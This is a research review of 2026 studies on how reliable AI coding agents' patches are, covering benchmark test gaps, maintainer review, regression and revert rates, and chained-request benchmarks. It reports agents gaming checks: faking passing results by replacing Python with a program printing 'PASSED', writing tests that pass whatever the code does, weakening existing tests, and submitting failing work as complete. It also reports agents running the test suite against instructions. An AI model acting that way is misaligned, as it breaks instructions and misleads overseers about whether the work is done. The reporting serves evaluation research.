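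A larger study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found a higher error rate after strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests to run code near each fix that the existing tests had skipped. Then a model wrote subtly wrong patches that passed the tests, and the researchers used them to generate tests that would reject such patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

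In one task, agents had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if someone entered the password as a number.

Some of the new tests may be too demanding, since the request did not necessarily cover numeric passwords. The researchers tried to limit this by loosening tests that rejected patches equivalent to the developers' fix, but language models made many of those judgements. The true error rate could also be higher than 19.8%, because the number of gaps researchers find depends on how hard they look. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to generate extra tests, found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, while Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 251.

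Wrong patches from agents often have a different cause from GenProg's. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to false claims the agent had made while working. The agents' claims about the requirements were wrong less often (about 5.5%) than their claims about the existing code (13.5%) or about how a fix would work (14.7%). Most false claims did no harm. Correcting one that had caused a defect led the agent to repair that defect 89% of the time, but solved the whole task only 11.5% of the time. Often other defects remained, or the tests did not cover the repaired behaviour.

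Success rates for security patches depend heavily on the check used. In *PatchBench* (2026), the best system, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 98.1% on a check for memory errors and 89.7% on the projects' unit tests, but only 70.9% on the benchmark's full standard. The average across 11 systems on that standard was 63.4%.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes go into a project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all.

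METR corrected for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The corrected scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the test-based scores.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they broke other code or did not solve the problem, but others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejection rate is not an error rate. Maintainers also could not run the usual automated checks, and the agents could not respond to feedback, as a human contributor normally would. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

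### Why a pass rate is usually an upper bound

Tests can accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. Let *p* be the share of patches that pass, *a* the share of passing patches that are wrong, and *r* the share of failing patches that are correct. The share of all patches that are correct is then *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. The pass rate overstates this share when *pa*, the share of all patches that pass but are wrong, is larger than (1 − *p*)*r*, the share that fail but are correct.

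In Yu and colleagues' results for the leading agent, 16.6% of all tasks had patches that passed the original tests but were wrong, and another 21.2% of tasks failed those tests. The pass rate would understate the agent's success only if more than three quarters of those failures were correct patches. That is unlikely, since maintainers who reviewed a small sample of failing patches for METR, covering 27 issues, found valid ones for only one issue.

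The gap between passing and being correct tends to grow when people select for passing. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that a security patch can pass because it disables the vulnerable feature or handles only the input used to demonstrate the attack. Developers increasingly train models on runs that passed, so each incorrect patch that passes trains the model to write more like it. Choosing AI experiments by their scores carries a similar risk.

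### How far newer benchmarks have closed the gap

Newer benchmarks have mostly fixed tests that reject correct patches. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), engineers and AI agents audited SWE-Bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Most of the problems were requirements missing from the instructions or faults in the grading set-up. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

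The new version also grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project. The old version ran the tests in the environment where the agent had just been working, so a script that changed no source code got full marks by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". GenProg's PHP tests had a similar weakness, because the patched program could affect the software that graded it.

Dan and colleagues classed only 34 tasks, under 5% of the original set, as having insufficient tests. In one, an agent had to add a cache, which stores results for later use, but a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed the tests. The engineers added a check to one of the 34 tasks and discarded the other 33 rather than write new tests for them.

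More weak tests probably remain. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro and could strengthen the tests for about half of them, as on SWE-bench Verified. The audit for the new version relied mainly on a language model that read the instructions, the tests and the developers' fix without running any code. Such an audit can find behaviour that no test exercises, but it is more likely to miss a test that runs the right code and checks too little of the result. The 99.4% is therefore better evidence that agents can pass these tests than that nearly all their patches are correct.

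## How often coding agents break working code in one change

Regression rates for a single request to a coding agent vary widely. On one machine learning codebase, 16% to 45% of agents' patches broke at least one existing test. In open-source projects, developers reverted (withdrew) only 0.2% to 1.4% of the commits made by three agents. Two of the three had a smaller share of their commits reverted than humans did.

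### Changes to a machine learning compiler

The 16% to 45% range comes from *TensorBench*, a benchmark published in June 2026. Its tasks are changes to Scorch, an open-source extension of the machine learning library PyTorch. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a vector or a matrix. If most of the numbers are zero, the tensor is called sparse, and a program can save time and memory by storing only the nonzero numbers and their positions. Scorch is a compiler that generates C++ code for operations on sparse tensors, such as multiplying two sparse matrices. Many operations share the same parts of the compiler, so a mistake in one part can corrupt the results of every operation that uses it.

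The benchmark has 199 tasks, of which 194 ask for a new feature and five for a refactoring. A language model wrote all but one of the task descriptions, and the researchers inspected them all. The median successful patch from the strongest agent changed 808 lines.

Scorch already had between 160 and 280 test functions, depending on the version. A typical one works like this:

1. Fill a matrix with random numbers and set about 80% of them to zero.
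2. Multiply it by a random vector in Scorch, once for each of three ways of storing a sparse matrix.
3. Do the same multiplication in ordinary PyTorch, with all the zeros stored.
4. Fail if the results differ by more than a small tolerance.

The tests take their expected values from PyTorch, so nobody has to write them by hand, and the tests can cover many shapes and storage formats. For example, they can catch a loop that skips the last entry in a list of positions, which a few hand-written cases might miss.

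The agents also had to write tests for each new feature. A patch passed only if all the existing tests and all the agent's own tests succeeded.

| Model | Passed | Broke an existing test | Broke no existing test but failed a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% | 24.6% |
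| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28.1% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 44.7% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.1% | 45.2% | 32.7% |

Claude improved on both measures from one version to the next, but the three GPT models, which all ran in OpenAI's Codex, improved less steadily. From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4, the pass rate rose slightly, but the share of patches that broke existing tests also rose, from 28.1% to 36.7%. GPT-5.4 wrote 22 fewer patches that failed only their own tests and 17 more that broke existing tests, a net gain of five passes. Each agent tried each task once, so chance could easily explain the five extra passes and might also explain the 17 extra regressions. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 on both measures.

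The pass rates have a serious weakness, because the agent's own tests are the main check on the new feature. One task asked for dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 600 lines and 53 tests. All 187 existing tests and 52 of the new ones passed. The remaining test failed because the new code silently converted 64-bit numbers to 32-bit ones, which loses precision. If the agent had not written that test, the same faulty code would have counted as a success, so an agent can score higher by testing less. Two language models checked the runs for tests that would pass whatever the code did. They flagged such tests in 25.5% of the runs they judged for Qwen3-Coder and 17.9% for Gemini, but in none for the three GPT models.

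This problem mostly doesn't affect the regression rates, since Scorch's developers wrote the existing tests. An agent could still weaken those tests, but the auditors flagged that in fewer than 2% of each agent's judged runs.

It is harder to say how far the regression rates apply elsewhere. Every task description included an instruction not to run the test suite, but some agents ran it anyway, including Claude Opus 4.7 in 33 of its 129 successful runs. Developers would normally let an agent run the tests and fix what it had broken, so these rates are closer to a measure of first-draft quality. Many tasks also required changes to shared parts of the compiler, where mistakes do more damage and the tests are more likely to detect them. The two strongest agents both failed 31 tasks, mostly ones that required changes to the compiler's internal structure. They were better at adding operations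 that fitted the existing structure.

The five refactoring tasks are too few to measure regressions reliably, though they would otherwise be the cleanest test because they require no new behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 passed three each, while the much weaker Qwen3-Coder passed four.

### The same damage counted by test

The share of tests that an agent breaks is usually much lower than the share of its patches that break at least one test. In the baseline experiment by Alonso and colleagues, where the agent worked without a map of related tests, it broke 6.08% of tests, and 30.2% of its patches broke at least one. It broke an average of 6.5 tests per patch. Three patches broke every existing test for their task, and without two of these the agent would have broken about 1.8% of tests.

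The agent in that experiment was also far from the best available. It ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model compressed to fit on consumer hardware, and solved 31% of the tasks. The experiment is better evidence that regressions cluster in a few bad patches than of how often a leading agent causes them.

*WideSWE* gives more recent figures for seven agents on tasks that require coordinated changes to several repositories (separately stored codebases). The agents broke between about 1% and 7% of the tests that should have kept passing. The same GPT model broke about 1% in Codex and about 7% in another agent program, so the software around a model can matter a great deal. All seven agents broke a larger share of tests when adding features than when fixing bugs.

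A low regression rate can also mean that an agent did very little, since an agent that submitted nothing would break no tests. In *WideSWE*, Gemini kept 97.2% of the existing tests passing, the second-best result, but passed only 8.7% of the tests for the requested changes.

All these rates are for single requests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which tests agents on long sequences of requests, regressions make up 44% of the agents' first failures.

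### Breaking changes by agents and by people

None of these benchmarks had human developers do the same tasks, so they do not show whether people would have broken less code. To compare agents with people, researchers have studied pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before someone merges it.

In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) built a tool that compares Python code before and after each edit and checks for 17 patterns of breaking change. A breaking change alters a part of a program that other code relies on, such as the name of a public function. The tool found potential breaking changes in 11.3% of pull requests by agents and 21.2% of those by humans.

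The rates per file patch, meaning the edits that one commit makes to one file, were 3.45% for agents and 7.40% for humans, but they varied with the type of work.

| Type of change | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvement | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents did better than people when they added features or fixed bugs, and worse when they reorganised or maintained existing code.

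The agents' overall advantage may partly reflect the size of the pull requests. Human pull requests contained about 36 file patches on average and agents' about five, and a larger pull request has more chances to break something. Human breaking changes were also more concentrated, with about 13 affected file patches in each affected pull request, compared with 1.5 for agents. A few very large human pull requests could therefore account for much of the difference per file patch.

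A breaking change is also not necessarily a regression, because developers sometimes break compatibility on purpose, and nobody may be using the function they renamed. The tool cannot distinguish these cases from regressions. It also misses faults that don't change a function's name or parameters, such as a miscalculated discount. Most of the dataset's agent pull requests are from the first seven months of 2025, so the agents are much older than those in *TensorBench*.

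### Reverts and follow-up fixes

Companies and open-source projects also record what happens after a change is live. Among studies of these records, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest rise in output. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the request. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

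That share is a rough guide to how often changes turn out to be bad. Reverts per developer still rose by a factor of about 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8 and bug-fix pull requests by a factor of 2.6. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones that AI had introduced.

He and colleagues also compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with the others. The labelled ones were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts because developers seldom labelled their reverts as AI-authored, so the difference does not show that the company reverted AI code less often. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, since their measures miss defects and incidents that did not lead to a revert or a quick fix.

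In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), Tran, Lewis and colleagues, who all work at Google, studied a company where logging tools record which characters of code came from AI. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the AI-generated share of the company's code rose from 29% to 69%. Developers reverted AI-generated C++ changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. But the AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often, and reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that had to be resolved before submission. These ratios are not adjusted for size, and the AI-generated changes were larger, with a median of 89 lines against 33. They also include code from autocomplete, not only from agents.

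*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compares agents' commits with human commits in the same open-source projects. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits. They reverted 0.17% of Aider's commits, compared with 0.90% of human commits, but 1.38% of OpenHands' commits, compared with 1.03% of human commits. Many agents leave no trace in a project's history, so some of the commits counted as human were probably written by AI.

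Khosravani and Mockus also used a coarse version of SZZ, an algorithm that traces a bug fix back to a suspect commit. When a human fixed a bug in a file, the previous commit to that file came from an agent less often than the agent's share of all commits would predict. For Claude Code, it was a third as often as predicted. The count includes only bugs that humans fixed, so it could make agents look much better than they are if they usually fix their own bugs.

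Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that the same agent had written 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merged pull requests. They searched for later bug-fix pull requests that edited one of the same files within 30 days, and a language model judged whether each one corrected the specific earlier change. A human checked a sample of the fixes the model had accepted and agreed with 90% of them.

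By this measure, agents did worse than people, with 3.68% of their merged pull requests needing a fix, compared with 2.34% of those by humans in the same period. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Some of the fixes repaired the new feature itself, so these are not purely regression rates either. For both groups, the rates exclude fixes that came after 30 days or changed only other files.

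Ferdous and colleagues cite a still higher ratio from CodeRabbit, which reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human-written code across 470 pull requests. CodeRabbit sells an AI code-review service, so it benefits if customers think AI code needs more review. It also counted possible problems, a much broader category than regressions, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often agents break working software.

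### Why both kinds of evidence can be right

A benchmark measures what an agent submits. A revert rate measures what is left after people and programs have checked the change and someone has noticed a remaining fault. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let *q* be the share of submitted patches with a regression, and let *c* be the catch rate, the share of those that checks stop before anyone merges them. Let *d* be the share of the remaining faulty patches that someone later reverts. If the checks reject only faulty patches, the revert rate among merged patches is

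*q*(1 − *c*)*d* / (1 − *qc*).

A low revert rate can come from good checks or from faults that nobody notices. Suppose 20% of patches contain a regression, checks stop 90% of those, and developers eventually revert half of the rest. Developers then revert about 1.2% of merged patches, and another 1.2% still contain a regression. If checks instead stop only half of the faulty patches and developers revert only 11% of the rest, the revert rate is still about 1.2%, but about 10% of merged patches contain a regression that nobody has reverted.

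There is good evidence that checks remove many bad changes. At the company that Tran and colleagues studied, AI-generated code had more trouble before submission and slightly fewer reverts afterwards, as we would expect if the checks were effective. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that developers closed 21.6% of 33,596 agent pull requests without merging them. Many of those were not faulty, though. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests were clear failures by the agent.

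Agents also catch some of their own errors before committing, and studies of project histories can't count these. *Between the Commits* (2026) used session transcripts to study a codebase written entirely by AI. In 105 episodes of code generation, tests exposed four defects in the program (3.8%) and eight errors in the tests. The sample is tiny, but it shows what agents can catch by running their tests, which the agents in *TensorBench* did not do.

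Human review, however, is declining. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The revert data cannot show whether the automated reviewers caught about as many faults as people had, or whether more faults got through and nobody reverted them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 58% of the agent pull requests that received any review were reviewed only by agents.

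The same trend appears in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Humans typically reviewed pull requests with traceable AI use less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI and 46% for the rest. An agent that runs machine learning experiments on its own code may get no human review. In that case, its regression rate is probably closer to the benchmark figures than to the revert rates, although it would be lower than in *TensorBench* if the agent ran good tests.

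Developers also choose which work to give to agents. In He and colleagues' study, AI use raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was not statistically significant. If people keep agents away from old and fragile code, or give them safer changes, agents will look more reliable than they would on unselected work. *TensorBench* has no such selection because every agent gets every task.

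Finally, teams often repair a faulty change without reverting it, and some damage is neither repaired nor reverted. At the company in Tran and colleagues' study, processor use grew about 5% more over the year in functions written mostly by AI than in those written mostly by humans, and memory use grew about 8% more. The AI-generated code used more explicit loops and fewer of the company's optimised library functions. Code like this can return the right answer and pass its tests, so a developer may have no reason to revert it.

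## What happens when agents build on their own unchecked code

Most of the figures so far describe single requests, usually to change code that people wrote. An agent that works alone for days soon has to build on its own code, including mistakes nobody has noticed. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents build on their own code.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, took 100 stretches of history from 68 Python projects, each covering 233 days and 71 commits on average. Agents start from the earliest version and try to make it pass the tests of the latest one, in up to 20 rounds. Each round works like this:

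1. The benchmark software runs the tests and lists those that should pass but don't.
2. One agent, the architect, reads the list and the code and writes up to five requirements.
3. Another agent, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. It may read the tests but not run them.

The researchers tested 20 models and recorded the share of tasks each finished without a regression in any round. This share was below 25% for most models, and only two versions of Claude Opus exceeded 50%.

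This result is a percentage of each model's tasks, so it does not mean that 75% of AI models break working code. A model that scores 25% caused at least one regression in 75% of its tasks, though it may have repaired some of those regressions in later rounds.

The measure is also strict, because one broken test in any round is enough to fail. A model that used all 20 rounds would score 25% if it had about a 7% chance of causing a regression in each. Weaker models tended to use more rounds, which gave them more chances to break something. As in *TensorBench*, the agents that wrote the code could not run the tests, so they probably broke more than they would in normal use. There is little evidence that regressions became more frequent as the work went on, since they did so for only 12 of the 20 models.

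Unlike *SWE-CI*, the benchmark *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released as EvoClaw, compares agents building on their own code with agents doing the same work from clean code. It gave agents 98 development goals from seven projects under two conditions. In one, the agent started each goal from the human developers' code. In the other, it kept working on the code it had written for the earlier goals. The score rewards an agent for each required test it makes pass and penalises it for each existing test it breaks.

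Scores fell from over 80% when agents built on the developers' code to at most 38% when they built on their own. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, but broken tests accumulated.

A test broken early on can keep failing and lower the score at every later goal, so that drop does not show how often agents made new mistakes. It also doesn't show whether mistakes were the main problem, since an agent's code might be correct but so badly organised that later changes go wrong.

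In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how agents' code changes as the agents extend it. Agents wrote 36 programs from scratch and extended them over a total of 196 steps. The instructions specified only what each program had to do, so the agents had to build on designs they had chosen themselves. For example, one program searches source code, at first only in Python files, and later requests add five more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program then has to rewrite much of it.

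The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps, or 28.1% excluding tests from earlier steps. In 77% of the runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. The agents' code was 2.3 times as repetitive and wordy as the code in 473 open-source projects. Telling the agents to avoid such code made their first versions cleaner, but the code generally still got worse as they extended it.

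Messy code is not a regression, though, and Orlanski and colleagues did not test whether it caused the later failures.

### Chains of twenty requests

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a November 2026 paper by Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon, has the most direct evidence on this. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The researchers built it in four steps:

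1. They looked for runs of commits in which developers had changed both the program and its tests. The new tests had to fail before the change and pass after it.
2. A language model wrote a specification for each change from the tests and the developers' messages, without seeing the developers' code.
3. Three models from different companies checked whether the specification covered everything the tests required. All three had to accept it.
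4. The researchers confirmed that the developers' own changes passed every required test at all 20 points in the chain.

The agent gets each request in a fresh conversation, along with the code as it stood after the previous request. It does not know that the request is part of a chain. After each request, hidden tests check both the new behaviour and the behaviour that earlier requests established. The agent never learns whether its work passed, and the next request follows either way.

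Ten models attempted every chain eight times. The table gives the share of attempts with each outcome.

| Model | Final code passed every test | Passed, with no failure along the way | At least one regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
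| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

On average, the models completed 51.4% of chains, including 39.6% without ever missing a request or breaking a test. In the other completed chains, about 12% of the total, something failed along the way but worked again by the end.

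Starting from the developers' code, the same models completed 93% to 97% of a sample of single requests. An independent 5% chance of failure at each of 20 requests would leave only 36% of chains without a failure. The researchers found that a constant failure rate per request predicts the stricter results to within three percentage points. The fall from about 95% to 51% is therefore not evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. The stricter measure could not show such an effect, because it ignores everything after the first failure.

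### Agents mostly broke their own earlier work

An agent's change broke an existing test in 1,251 cases. In 1,111 of them (89%), at least one broken test came from an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken its own earlier work. When such a break was the first failure in its chain, the affected request was typically three requests back. In 38.5% of all first failures, the new feature passed its own tests and only older behaviour broke, so testing the new feature alone would have missed the failure.

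One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to change how Python treats it. Each decorator had to turn the function into a command, even when used alone. GPT-5.6 did this correctly.

Request 9 was to make the three labels work together on one function. In its new conversation, the agent searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. It saw that the labels were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. After its redesign, the labels worked together, but a function with only one of the two supporting labels no longer became a command. The agent's checks passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed from then until the end of the chain. Four other models broke the same two tests on their first attempt, and five completed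 the request.

BOBA-Bench probably makes such breaks more common than they would be in a well-run project, where the tests for request 8 would have been in the codebase and the agent could have run them before submitting its code for request 9. BOBA-Bench hides these tests, and the researchers also told agents not to modify tests. In a side experiment, leaving the tests for earlier requests visible raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for the two models with reliable data.

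Hiding the updated tests can mislead an agent. In a project called lkml, Claude Fable 5 had followed earlier requests to write a name without a colon after it. The developers had updated two old tests to match, but the agent could see only the outdated versions, which still expected the colon. While working on an unrelated request, it found these two tests failing and added the colon. All the visible tests then passed, but two hidden ones failed. The agent fixed the error three requests later.

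### Poor code or unnoticed mistakes

To find out whether agents' code is a worse foundation than people's, the researchers had each model attempt the same request starting from the developers' code and, separately, from its own code. The model had produced its own code by retrying each earlier request until the hidden tests passed. Both starting points therefore passed the hidden tests and differed only in who had written them.

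Across eleven models, the success rate was on average about 1 percentage point lower when agents started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The difference ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher, and was statistically significant for three models. The experiment could use only points that the agent had reached with everything correct, which probably favours easier projects. Still, it suggests that the messiness in Orlanski and colleagues' results is not the main reason chains fail, at least over 20 requests in small projects.

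The researchers then tested the effect of unnoticed mistakes. They took cases where the code a model submitted as finished had failed the hidden tests, and gave the model the next request as if nothing were wrong. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, so the old mistake could not count twice.

Agents fail more often in difficult parts of a project, where the next request is probably difficult too, so it would be unfair to simply compare requests that followed incorrect work with requests that followed correct work. To account for this, the researchers had each of three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code instead of its own. If difficulty alone explained the failures, each model should have failed about as often with the developers' code.

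| Model | Failed after a correct request | Failed after an unnoticed mistake | Failed on those same requests from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not tested |

The requests after a mistake were harder for two of the three models. Harder requests explain about half of the original 18-point gap for Claude Fable 5 and more than a third of the 24-point gap for GPT-6 Astra. The broken code accounts for the rest, which was 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3. The estimate for Fable 5 is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Averaged over the three models, failures were a little more than twice as common on the broken code.

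The control also replaced the agent's code with code written by people, but the authorship experiment suggests that this accounts for only about a point of the effect. Clutter in the conversation does not explain the effect either, because three models did no better when they got the next request in a fresh conversation on the same broken code.

In the main runs, new failures occurred in 6.6% of requests when all earlier tests were passing and in 15.8% when at least one was already failing. These figures cover all ten models, but they are weaker evidence because the failing chains may have been harder throughout.

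Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, and those usually recovered within one or two requests. In 14% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the agent left at least one earlier failure unfixed.

### Why agents did not notice

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run barely predicted whether the hidden tests would pass. Of all submissions, 8.6% failed the hidden tests for the new request, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing run. An agent that misunderstands a request will usually write checks that contain the same misunderstanding.

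Agents sometimes submitted code even though their own tests had failed. In an earlier set of runs, the researchers examined 300 requests that agents had wrongly submitted as complete. In at least 43 of them, the agent's test run had reported a failure in a test that also failed in the hidden check.

A second agent might catch what the first one missed, so the researchers also tested models as reviewers. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct one from another attempt by the same model at the same request. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. Reviewers could run the code and write their own tests before accepting or rejecting the work.

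The reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. They failed in different ways:

- The Claude and GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted most of what they saw, including 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations.
- The three GPT models rejected far more, including 41% to 58% of the correct implementations. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of the wrong ones and 58% of the correct ones, so its verdict carried almost no information.

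Claude Opus 5.5 did best, catching about 23% of the wrong implementations and rejecting 8% of the correct ones. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of those by other models.

AI code review probably catches ordinary mistakes at a higher rate than these figures show. The wrong implementations all came from requests that an agent had already tested and submitted as finished, so the sample leaves out the mistakes that are easiest to find.

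Some of the "wrong" implementations may also have been reasonable. A language model re-ran the failures that a first analysis had blamed on the benchmark, along with some it could not classify. The model confirmed that the hidden tests were too strict or contradicted the specification in 795 cases, or 17% of all failures in the main runs. If the review sample had a similar share, accepting those implementations would not clearly be an error. But that share is too small to explain why seven of the ten reviewers accepted more than three quarters of the wrong implementations.

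### What one message from outside can repair

Agents that cannot find their own mistakes might do better if told that a mistake exists. The researchers repeated the chains with one change. Whenever a request left any of the chain's hidden tests failing, the agent received the same specification again, with a message that external verification had failed but no description of the problem. The agent had one chance to repair the code, in a fresh conversation, before the next request. Request 20 had no repair round.

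Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3 and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. With the message, 28% to 60% of newly failing tests passed after the next request, compared with the 8% to 30% that agents happened to fix without it.

The message also led to more regressions. The share of chains with at least one regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points across the models, and the increase was significant for four of them. This is probably because the agent no longer had the conversation where it wrote the code. It had to work out from the code what it had done, find an unspecified fault and change something, which gave it another chance to break working behaviour.

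Successful repairs seem to remove most of the later harm. In a version of the experiment where models worked in one continuous conversation, they failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, about as often as after correct work. After an unsuccessful repair, they failed 23% to 31% of the time. But the repaired mistakes were probably the easier ones, so part of this gap may reflect differences between the requests.

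More specific feedback worked better. When given the names of the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failed requests in one round, compared with 16.8% after the bare message. Repeating the bare message for up to four rounds raised the repair rate to only 28.8%. But naming the failing tests also led Opus 5.5 to break another test more often, in 12% of repair rounds compared with 7.2% after the bare message.

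### When the check is wrong

Real checks sometimes reject correct work, as flaky tests do. To measure the effect of these false rejections, the researchers sent the failure message after some work that had passed every test. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 chains.

| When the agent got a failure message | Chains completed | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 69% | 20% |
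| After failed work only | 76% | 28% |
| Also after 1 in 10 correct submissions | 71% | 41% |
| Also after half of correct submissions | 67% | 44% |

When false alarms followed half of the correct submissions, the feedback no longer helped, and more than twice as many chains had a regression as with no feedback. The drop from 76% to 71% could be chance, since each row covers only 100 chains. Results for the other models are incomplete, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 also completed about as many chains with frequent false alarms as with no feedback.

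False alarms did less harm when the agent kept one continuous conversation. GPT-6 Astra broke correct work after 1.7% of false alarms in that setup, compared with about 4% when it had to start afresh. With a continuous conversation, false alarms after one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points for the two models tested, but false alarms after half of them still removed most of the benefit. An agent that remembers what it did may be better able to recognise that nothing is wrong.

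### How far the results carry over

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and its projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of a project's first chain. Small Python programs are common in machine learning research, but only 15 of the 140 projects are scientific or numerical. In a larger codebase, an agent might find it harder to see what a change affects, but it would often have more tests to run, so the net effect on the regression rate is hard to predict.

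The specifications are a more serious weakness. Language models wrote and checked all of them, and people have not yet reviewed a sample. When two models tried the requests one at a time, starting from the developers' code, neither model completed about 20% of the requests in any of 16 attempts. Some of these requests may be missing information, although the researchers checked them for gaps before keeping them and rewrote some. Agents in chains did only slightly worse on these requests than on the others, so these requests do not explain the low completion rates.

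The models may also have seen the answers during training. Nearly all the code is older than their training data, and three Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word. They did not complete measurably more chains in the projects they had memorised, but the samples were too small to rule out an effect.

The software around the model seems to matter less here than in *WideSWE*. The researchers ran four of the models in three other agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex, on 58 of the chains. None of these programs raised completion for any model, and GLM-5.3-Flash caused more regressions in all three.

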